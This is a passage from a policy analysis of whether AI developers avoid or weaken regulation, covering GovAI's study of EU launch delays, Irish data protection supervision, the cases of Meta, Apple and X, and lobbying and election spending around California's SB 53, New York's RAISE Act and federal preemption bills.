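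If the report did cause it, the way token issuers operated explains why. They sold to investors around the world, so they could exclude Americans and still find buyers, as some did. They needed few local intermediaries, and they could often change their legal home without moving much of the business. The study mostly records where issuers registered their companies, so some of the "moves" may have changed little besides the registered address.

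A frontier developer has fewer ways to benefit from relocating than a token issuer had. Its duties depend on where its customers are, and it cannot easily replace a large American company that pays for Claude every month with a buyer in another country. The issuer could raise the money it needed in a single sale, but a developer that leaves a market loses revenue for as long as it stays out.

The closest equivalent to a token issuer would be a start-up that releases an open-weight frontier model and has no paying customers in the regulated states. It could decline to offer the model to Californians at almost no cost, and people there could still download copies that others had posted elsewhere.

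## Why have AI companies delayed or withheld launches in the EU?

A 2026 study of 375 model releases by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that data protection law was behind most of the delays it counted. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. But its data end in May 2026, shortly before the Commission could fine developers for breaching the Act's general-purpose AI duties.

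The delays are relevant to regulatory arbitrage because companies treated one jurisdiction differently on account of its laws. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as products that had reached Europe late or not at all, and attributed every case to European regulation. These cases support concerns about arbitrage under transparency laws only if the rules behind them resemble those laws.

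### What the study counted

GovAI's researchers collected the language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States. When a model reached the EU or the UK late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
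| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for a model while it ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

These percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived, and they give a small model the same weight as a flagship. The third row therefore better shows whether Europeans could use the best AI available. In eight years, they had to wait for the top-ranked model once, and developers could use it through Anthropic's API during that wait.

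The study describes 68 delays and non-releases, but this total appears to count a model twice if it was affected in both the EU and the UK. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which adds up to 67, and rounding can explain the missing case. If each model were counted only once, almost no model could have been delayed in both places, which is unlikely because the EU and the UK have similar data protection laws. The number of models affected is probably much closer to 41 than to 68.

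Meta considerably raises the overall rate of delayed or withheld releases in the EU. Its own rate was more than twice as high, so the other three companies together must have delayed or withheld less than 11% of their releases.

Delays have also become rarer. GovAI suggests two explanations: the companies have grown from research groups into commercial organizations with experienced compliance staff, and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The absence of delays in early 2026 is encouraging but covers only five months. If the four companies had released 20 models in that time, each with the long-run 11% chance of delay in the EU, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing no delays.

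### How reliable are the causes?

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three cases fall in neither group.

The researchers had to infer these causes from outside the companies, and the report has not gone through formal peer review. Companies also have reasons to blame regulation in public, since doing so puts pressure on legislators and sounds better than admitting that a product isn't ready or that there are too few chips to serve another continent. Still, even if a third of the 56 attributions to regulation were wrong, regulation would remain the main cause in 37 cases, just over half of the total.

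It is harder to say which law was responsible. About 26 of the 68 cases happened in the UK, where neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms) applies. A company might still treat Europe as one region and hold a product back from the UK because of an EU rule.

The comparison also shows that the text of data protection law cannot fully explain the delays. Britain kept the EU's rules largely intact after Brexit, yet saw about 15 fewer delays. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to AI. Language is another possible explanation, since a model that works only in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for most of the EU.

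British regulators have since pressed developers too. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office announced that ten developers, including all four in GovAI's study, had changed their data protection practices or agreed to do so, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. X and xAI were not among them, and the regulator is investigating both. If launch delays remain rare in Britain under this closer supervision, that would suggest companies care more about clear expectations than lenient ones.

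GovAI's study measured when companies released models, not how many people or businesses used them. Press coverage has sometimes gone further. Markeviciute writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but a European firm that could not get one model for two months might have used another.

### The Irish regulator's own count

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2026 it published a report on its work with AI products from 2021 to 2025. The report's figures are a partial check on GovAI's because the regulator took part in the decisions.

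Most of this supervision is voluntary and happens before a launch. William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), a law firm's account of the report, describes how it works:

1. A company approaches the regulator, preferably at least eight weeks before the planned launch, and explains what personal data the product will use.
2. The regulator asks questions, examines the company's risk assessments and recommends changes. Of the AI products that launched in the EU in 2024 and 2025 after this process, 59% received recommendations, typically three.
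3. The company decides what to change. The recommendations are not binding, and the regulator does not certify that a product is lawful.
4. If a serious problem remains, the regulator can use its formal powers.

If the Data Protection Commission (DPC) finds a serious problem or needs more time, it can also ask a company to pause voluntarily, according to Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026). In urgent cases, it can ask Ireland's High Court to stop the company from using the data.

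The regulator dealt with about 180 AI products and services over the five years. It reports that 95% launched without any delay due to its involvement and that nine launches were delayed or canceled: one in 2022, one in 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025. The number of generative AI products it dealt with rose from 25 in 2023 to 36 in 2024 and 82 in 2025. If every delayed or canceled launch in those years involved generative AI, the share of generative AI products affected was 4% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. That is no lasting decline, and with so few cases even the 2024 peak could be chance.

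The Irish figure of 5% is lower than GovAI's 11%, but the two measure different things. The 180 products in the Irish regulator's count include recommendation systems and facial recognition, as well as products from companies GovAI did not study, such as Airbnb and TikTok. The regulator also counts only delays due to its own involvement. A product that a company decided by itself to keep out of Europe would appear in GovAI's data but not as a delay in Ireland's.

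Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has an interest in a low rate of delays, which supports its argument that innovation and rigorous data protection "are not mutually exclusive" (quoted in ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Lancieri and colleagues, who regard the DPC as captured by the companies it supervises, would read a low rate as a sign of leniency.

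Companies also cause some of the delays that they blame on regulators. Many approached the Irish regulator much later than the recommended eight weeks before launch. Some claimed in general terms to comply but gave no evidence, and so could not finish the process before their planned launch dates, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). If a company starts its paperwork three weeks before launch and finishes five weeks late, both the law and the company contributed to the delay, but an outsider who sees only the late launch will probably blame the law.

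### Delays blamed on data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. Getting consent from everyone whose words appear in a training set is impractical, so AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use the data if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The company must tell those people how it is using their data and allow them to object.

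For a long time, companies were unsure how regulators would apply this test to AI training. By the summer of 2023, the Irish regulator had noticed several conflicting interpretations, so it asked the board of European data protection authorities for an opinion. The board's opinion set out general criteria in 2024. A company that launched before the opinion risked relying on an interpretation that regulators would later reject.

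*Claude 3 Opus.* Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024. When journalists at the technology site TNW tried to use them, the web version was not available in their region (*Europe, meet Claude*, 2024). Anthropic opened the web version, the iPhone app and a plan for business teams to Europeans on 14 May. Opus, the strongest of the models, required a subscription of €18 a month plus tax, so most of the people who had to wait for it were potential paying customers.

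Anthropic's announcement, *Claude is now available in Europe* (2024), gave no reason for the wait. Heise's *Claude now also available in Europe* cited media reports that blamed stricter data protection rules. The Decoder reported that, at launch, Anthropic made its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for European users' data and set the retention period at 30 days. These changes fit the data protection explanation, but they do not prove that the law caused the delay, because a company entering Europe for ordinary commercial reasons would have to make similar arrangements.

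The 71 days reflect a late market entry more than an attempt to avoid a law. Before May 2024, Europeans could use Claude only through the API or by disguising their location, so Anthropic had not offered its consumer service in the EU with earlier models either. It did not single out Opus to keep it away from European regulators, and it stayed in the market after launching.

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train its Llama language models on users' personal data. The Irish regulator found the notices to users confusing and the objection form hard to find and complete. It also doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis. It asked Meta to pause the plan, and Meta agreed. CEPA, a think tank, describes Meta as "forced to pause", but Legal 500 describes a voluntary pause at the regulator's request. These descriptions are closer than they sound, because refusing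 could have led to a court case.

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which can handle images and sound as well as text, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the decision also covered future multimodal models. The decision could prevent companies that built services on these models from offering those services in Europe, according to Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*. Meta also sold its Ray-Ban smart glasses in Europe without their AI features.

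Meta still planned to offer the text-only version of its largest Llama 3 model in the EU, The Decoder reported, so it was not objecting to every rule that applies to a language model. It also planned to release the multimodal model in Britain despite the similar law there, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Both plans fit GovAI's findings that images, audio and video face greater barriers than text, and that the EU's enforcement matters as well as the wording of its law. Photographs and recordings can identify people by their faces and voices, which may be why companies see more legal risk in them.

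After the pause, Meta returned to the Irish regulator in February 2025 with new risk assessments, better notices and measures to remove identifying details from the data. The regulator found no grounds for further action at that time. The pause led Meta to change its practice and gave Europeans protections they would not otherwise have had. Withholding the multimodal model was much closer to arbitrage, because it let Meta avoid a legal risk in Europe while keeping its advertising business there.

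*Launching first.* X, the social network, used Europeans' posts to train Grok and refused to stop when the Irish regulator objected. In August 2024 the regulator applied to the High Court, and X then undertook to stop and to delete the data it had collected. This case would not appear in a count of delayed launches, because X delayed nothing. Few delays in a jurisdiction may therefore mean that companies comply easily or that they ignore the rules until a court becomes involved.

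Other companies adapted their products without a public dispute. One wanted to train a model on every public post since its platform began. The Irish regulator thought that people who posted before 2014 could not have expected this, and the company agreed to leave those posts out.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple instead blamed the Digital Markets Act when it said in June 2024 that it would not release Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU that year. The act requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own. Apple argued that opening its new features to competitors could weaken users' privacy and security.

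Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief, rejected this explanation. She took Apple's decision as an admission that the features would shut out competitors in a market where it was already strong. In her view, the law was working as intended, and Apple could launch once it was willing to give competitors access.

Both accounts could be partly true. Giving competitors access takes engineering work, may create security problems, and removes an advantage that Apple would like to keep. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, so the law did not make a launch impossible. The delay does not show how much work the launch took or whether Apple could have finished sooner.

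Apple's case fits the definition of arbitrage more closely than the others. The company kept selling iPhones in Europe and held back only the features that might trigger an unwelcome duty. Few people were likely to stop buying iPhones over a missing writing assistant, so this put little revenue at risk. A company whose main product is the model has no equivalent option, for the revenue reasons given in the previous section.

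GovAI's study covered language model releases by four companies. It did not include Apple or count phone features, so it could have missed much of the Digital Markets Act's effect. It found that data protection was the main barrier to those releases, but a study of consumer devices might well reach a different conclusion.

### Did the AI Act delay anything?

Some observers have blamed the AI Act for delayed EU launches. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing linked recent delays by Apple to the Digital Markets Act, by Meta to the GDPR and by OpenAI to the AI Act (Taylor Wessing, 2024).

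The delay of an OpenAI product in 2024 is doubtful evidence about transparency duties, because the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. If the Act did cause the delay, OpenAI was either preparing for those requirements far in advance or reacting to another part of the law, such as its prohibitions on certain uses of AI. Those prohibitions limit what a product may do and have little to do with what its developer must publish.

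Sora is an even weaker example. OpenAI launched it in December 2024, and a month later it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot fully explain both delays. Data protection law is a better explanation, since Sora produces video, but OpenAI may also have lacked the computing power to serve more users.

GovAI's dataset includes ten months in which the general-purpose duties applied, from August 2025 to May 2026. The study found no strong evidence of delays due to the Act in that time, and no delays of public releases for any reason in the last five months. This gives the skeptics only limited support, because the Commission could not yet impose fines and a developer that launched without the required documents risked little. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning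 that enforcement could create barriers in the future.

There is less evidence about the months since August 2026. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab could not find training-data summaries for some of the newest models. This suggests that developers did not delay those models until the summaries were ready, although some of the models may not have needed one.

Companies sometimes blame regulation as a whole rather than a particular law. Matt Brittin, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, complained that the EU had introduced more than 100 digital laws since 2019, and said that their complexity was a bigger problem than their number. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* contrasts this complaint with civil society groups' view that safety should come first. If Brittin is right, an additional transparency law could contribute to a delay that no one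 would attribute to it. This effect would be hard to detect in a study like GovAI's, which looks for the primary cause in each case.

### Restricted models and American export controls

By 2026, companies were holding back some models for reasons unrelated to European law. GovAI names GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, which OpenAI and Anthropic released only to selected organizations.

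These releases do not count here as withholding from the EU, because most American customers could not use the models either. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it might help attackers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organizations that could use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees this as a possible template for responsible disclosure, in which defenders receive a dangerous capability before attackers do. Anthropic later said it was adding about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries.

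Europeans could still be at a disadvantage if American companies receive most of the invitations to use Mythos. A European bank without access would have to defend itself with weaker tools, while an American competitor might already have fixed the software they both use. But relaxing the GDPR or the AI Act would not give the bank access.

The American government has also blocked access directly. Its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

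Future counts of delayed launches will have to separate them by cause. Suppose researchers find that ten models are unavailable in the EU in 2027, and that American export controls explain six of them. Reporting only the total would make European law look more than twice as obstructive as it was.

### Why a duty to publish is different

Companies have withheld products from the EU mainly because of rules about data or design. Data protection law limited what data Meta could use to train its models, and the Digital Markets Act affected how Apple's features had to work with competitors' products. None of the companies in these cases cited a duty to publish safety information as its reason.

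The difference probably has more to do with how hard a mistake is to correct than with the size of the fines. A company that forgot to publish a document can write one in a few weeks, but a company that trained a model on data it had no right to use may have to train the model again. The maximum fines are similar, at 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 3% for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

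Delaying a launch is also more useful under data protection law than under transparency law. In 2024 Meta could not know whether regulators would accept its legal basis, but a year later it had a much better idea. A developer that has to publish a safety framework learns little by keeping its model off the market. It can publish a short version now and improve it if someone objects, which is roughly how developers have treated the EU's training-data summaries.

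However, a duty to disclose can delay a launch. Data protection law contains such duties, and companies have struggled with them. Transparency came up in 72% of the Irish regulator's recommendations, more often than any other issue, and Meta's confusing notices were part of the reason for its pause.

Under the GDPR, a poor notice can undermine a company's right to use people's data at all, because people need to understand what the company is doing with their data in order to object. Under SB 53, a developer with a poor safety framework may have to pay a fine, but it can keep selling the model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed went further and barred the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If that ban had survived, a developer unsure about a model would have had a reason to keep it out of New York.

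The EU's general-purpose AI duties mostly require documents and risk assessments, but since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market. The training-data summary is the duty most likely to cause a delay, because it can expose a developer to copyright claims over the data. The EU is also reviewing the AI Act's copyright provisions, and Markeviciute warns that applying them too rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to obtain in Europe. If the Commission began to treat an inadequate summary as a reason to take a model off the market, developers would have the same reason to wait that Meta had in 2024.

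## Do companies weaken the laws instead of avoiding them?

California and New York softened their frontier AI bills before any developer had to comply with them. In California, a legislative committee recorded that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. There is much less evidence about who obtained which change in New York and Brussels. Attempts in Congress to override the state laws altogether had not succeeded by the start of December 2026.

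### Why lobbying costs less than leaving

A company loses its Californian customers if it leaves the state, but keeps them if it persuades the legislature to weaken a law. Leaving California, New York and Illinois would cost Anthropic about $2.7 billion a year in lost earnings, based on the rough figures in the section on market value. The company spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Leaving the three states would cost it more than 300 times as much as a year of federal lobbying at that pace.

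Lobbyists can also point to a milder law elsewhere and ask legislators to match it, even if the company they represent doesn't move or threaten to. OpenAI made a similar argument when it urged Britain to compete for AI investment through its copyright rules.

One drawback of lobbying for a weaker law is that competitors benefit without paying for it. Companies often solve this problem by lobbying through trade associations, and it is easier to solve when the law covers only five or six developers. So although regulators can watch a small group more easily, the developers may also find it easier to organize.

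Savings on transparency paperwork probably explain little of this spending. Suppose a weaker law saved a developer $4 million a year for five years. A year of lobbying at Anthropic's rate of spending would pay for itself only if it raised the chance of getting that law by at least 42 percentage points. But companies lobby on many subjects. Infobae reports that Anthropic's lobbying included children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centers.

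The crypto industry's example suggests that an industry may lobby as well as leave. Token issuers could move abroad more easily than AI developers can, yet crypto's main political committee, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than either of the rival AI networks. However, the companies behind Fairshake may be less mobile than the token issuers were.

### Telling influence from coincidence

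A law that becomes weaker after companies lobby may have been weakened for other reasons. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it results from industry influence on policymakers and harms the public interest. A company's letter to a legislator is evidence of a request, but showing capture would also require evidence that the request changed the law and that the change harmed the public.

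The researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, and excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked how companies influence policy and counted the interviews that mentioned each channel:

| Channel | Interviews mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (shaping which problems policymakers consider) | 15 of 17 |
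| Advocacy, such as direct lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts record what a small group of experts had noticed and don't measure how powerful each channel is. But they are a reason not to rely on lobbying records, because agenda-setting, the channel experts mentioned most often, can happen without a registered lobbyist.

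Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. That differs from the classic theory of capture, in which established companies seek strict rules to keep out new competitors. Most also did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though they spoke before California, New York or Illinois had passed a frontier AI law.

### What opponents won in California

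In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed how legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Finally, they removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers.

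The lower penalty may matter most. In the earlier example of a company that stays in California, complying poorly cost $2 million, including a $1 million fine, and complying fully cost $5 million. Under the earlier bill's maximum fine of $10 million, complying poorly would have cost $11 million, so full compliance would have been cheaper. These figures are hypothetical, and the earlier bill scaled penalties to the violation, so a company might not have faced the maximum. Still, lowering the penalty made a thin safety framework less risky.

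California dropped its proposed audit requirement, but developers gained less from this once Illinois required annual audits from 2028, two years before California's would have begun. A company that wins a concession in one state can still face the same requirement in another, which helps explain why the industry wants Congress to override state laws.

The higher revenue threshold helped start-ups and their investors more than the largest developers, which exceed it anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to any revenue threshold. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing DeepSeek, and that the law should focus on a model's risk. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had made a similar point. The associations may have believed the argument,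 but their larger members would also benefit from rules that bind smaller competitors.

The committee attributed the changes to the bill's opponents as a group, without linking each change to an organization. The registered opponents were mostly business associations, and no leading AI developer was listed under its own name. A developer could still have objected through an association, because an association's letter can include a member's objections without identifying the member.

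*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's explanation supports this, but the legislature passed the bill without meeting three demands in the opponents' letter about the amended version. In that letter, the chamber and the two associations still called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and opposed special whistleblower protections for the AI industry.

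It is harder to say whether the concessions harmed the public. Newsom had vetoed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so legislators may have faced a choice between a weaker law and none. If the earlier version of SB 53 would have become law, the lobbying deprived the public of independent audits and larger fines, but if Newsom would have vetoed it, the concessions made the law possible.

### New York follows California

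California had already enacted a milder law that New York could copy when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Mondaq reports that the amendment she negotiated, which legislators introduced on 6 January 2026, adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. The final act also uses California's wording for safety frameworks, drops the deployment ban and reduces the penalties. These changes are the clearest case of a state moving towards another's milder rules.

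New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, however, and Illinois later chose the same one. The amended act also requires a transparency report for each new model, which the California committee had noted was missing from New York's bill. The two laws became more alike partly because New York gave up its strictest provisions and partly because it adopted duties that California already had.

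There is less evidence about who asked for these changes. Mondaq attributes the amendment to the governor's negotiations with lawmakers and names no company. Technology investors pledged more than $100 million to a new political network in August 2025, which could have made state politicians more cautious. But Hochul could also have wanted to match California's law, as Illinois legislators largely did later, to spare developers two sets of paperwork. The timing alone does not show which explanation is right.

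### Europe's Code and Omnibus

Companies tried to weaken the EU rules before the Code of Practice existed. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a researcher at a European think tank, described industry attempts to broaden the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. The Act exempts some open-source developers from certain duties. But its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so companies that wanted a high threshold did better in the United States.

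Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for the Commission, with companies, academics and civil society groups taking part, and issued the final text in July 2025 after three drafts. The Code asks developers to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where necessary, which suits companies that want to keep details private. Lobbying may explain this limit, but the drafters could also have chosen it themselves to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI rejected its copyright chapter, so the final text still contained terms that major developers disliked.

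The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, is a larger concession to business, but it mainly affects duties other than transparency. According to National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the general-purpose AI duties, which became enforceable in August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus is evidence that the EU will relax its AI rules under pressure, but not that developers escaped the transparency duties.

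### Asking Congress to override the states

A developer that successfully lobbies to weaken three state laws may still face a fourth the next year. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, would settle the matter in every state at once. Policy analysts said in May 2026 that large technology firms are increasingly asking Congress for preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

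Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the American government. This shows that at least one developer wanted relief, but not that the proposal led to any later bill.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Result by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
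| Annual defense bill for 2026 | Federal primacy over state AI laws | Failed |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Withholds some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous | Stalled by June 2026 |
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Displaces state laws only where they conflict with the federal one | Remained a draft |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Displaces state laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
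| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Sets national rules for frontier developers in place of state ones | Under revision |

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the first two attempts, and Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes Blackburn's draft. The executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold money from a $42.5 billion broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. New York finished amending the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315 after President Trump issued the order, so the threat did not stop either state.

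Supporters of preemption usually object to a "patchwork" of state laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the June draft, warned that fifty different laws could make the United States fall behind China. This argument is stronger for AI laws in general, which cover subjects from hiring discrimination to deepfakes, than for frontier transparency laws. Only three states have passed a frontier transparency law, and lawyers already regard the three laws as substantially harmonized.

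### What the companies and investors spent

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Infobae reports from company filings that Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the three combined, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The companies use different accounting methods, so the totals are not exactly comparable.

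Exame points out that a filing lists the subjects a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed a provision. OpenAI's subjects included safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. That protection could help companies coordinate on safety, so not all of this lobbying money went towards weaker rules.

Election spending was much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups ahead of the midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The total includes donors on both sides of the regulation debate.

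The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, which favors light federal rules. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter oversight and is backed by Anthropic, reported spending more than $63 million. Federal filings up to 20 October show lower totals of about $34 million for Leading the Future's network and $39 million for the groups seeking stronger safeguards, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Later spending and state races probably explain part of the gap, including the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

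Infobae reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said of the companies' lobbying that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Election spending was more evenly divided, and the groups seeking stricter rules spent more by either count.

The best-known contest involved Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35% to 39%. The money against him may have decided such a close race, but the result is poor evidence that spending wins elections, because the side that spent almost twice as much lost. The spending against him could still discourage other state legislators from writing such bills, if they want to avoid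 an $8 million campaign against them.

Spending also produced a backlash. After the race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI employees, though he had already given the same amount earlier in the year. This is firmer evidence of staff influence than the resignations discussed above, because employees objected to a particular act and Brockman then changed his plans. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties.

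Helping a candidate win does not guarantee that candidate's vote either. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, later endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

### Companies that ask for regulation

Some leading developers have supported laws that, under this theory, they would try to weaken. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and told legislators that without it, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Reuters reported that in September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Both companies also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, California bills on independent AI audits.

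Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits its commercial interest. The company wrote that the law would formalize practices it already followed and create a level playing field by requiring its competitors to follow them too. Its motives could be both commercial and sincere, and the endorsement alone doesn't show which mattered more.

The classic theory of capture fits less well. An established company that wanted to keep out newcomers would seek rules that burden small developers, but SB 53 spares developers below the revenue threshold from most duties. Anthropic praised that exemption in its letter, while the business associations opposed it.

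Anthropic's political spending is stronger evidence that it wants more than a law that requires what it already does. Public First supported candidates who favor stricter oversight, including Bores and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Stricter laws would probably bind Anthropic too, and backing them set it against investors who could spend heavily to defeat the candidates it prefers. But Anthropic might expect strict rules to hurt its competitors more.

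OpenAI's position is less clear. Its call for national rules is compatible with its earlier request for regulatory relief, because one federal law could both impose duties and remove state ones. Brockman's donations were his own and do not establish the company's policy. The auditing bills were also easy to support, since SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor.

### Would one national rule be weaker?

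A developer that sells in every state has to meet the strictest version of each duty. A single federal rule that replaces the state laws therefore lightens the burden whenever it is milder than the strictest state, even if it is tougher than most of them. The Great American AI Act, as its sponsors drafted it in June 2026, would have had mixed effects:

| Duty | Strictest state rule | Federal draft | Effect on developers |
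|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 days | Lighter |
| Independent audit | Once a year (Illinois, from 2028) | Every six months | Heavier |
| Maximum penalty | $3 million for a later violation | $1 million per violation per day | Heavier if a violation lasts more than three days |
| Summary of training data | Required by California's AB 2013 | Displaces the state requirement | Lighter |

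The draft kept the states' 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life, but companies would have had five times as long as in New York to report other incidents. However, it would have given outside auditors full access to company records, staff and systems twice a year, which no state requires. This uniform rule would probably have raised the standard for safety frameworks while weakening disclosure elsewhere.

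The draft would also have stopped states from responding to new risks in how companies build models. Its main provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, but three years is a long time in this industry. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called the restriction "a generational mistake". He also co-founded Public First, so he is a participant in this fight.

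Whether a national rule lowers the standard depends heavily on whether states may exceed it. A federal ceiling would force stricter states to relax their rules, while a federal floor can only add to developers' obligations. A company can say it supports federal regulation without saying which it wants.

By the end of 2026, Congress had begun to move towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act took over the June draft's safety provisions, and Representative Lori Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan was reportedly rewriting the bill to displace only state laws less stringent than its own provisions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican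 co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. That makes it easier for the industry to block a strict national law than to pass a lenient one. It also protects the state laws, because a company that wants Congress to override them also needs 60 votes.

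## What can a developer avoid without leaving or being noticed?

A developer can stay in every market, publish every document that outsiders look for, and still withhold much of what legislators wanted the transparency laws to reveal. Reputation and market size do little to prevent this, because customers cannot punish an omission they never hear about, and a company that discloses too little in California keeps its sales there.

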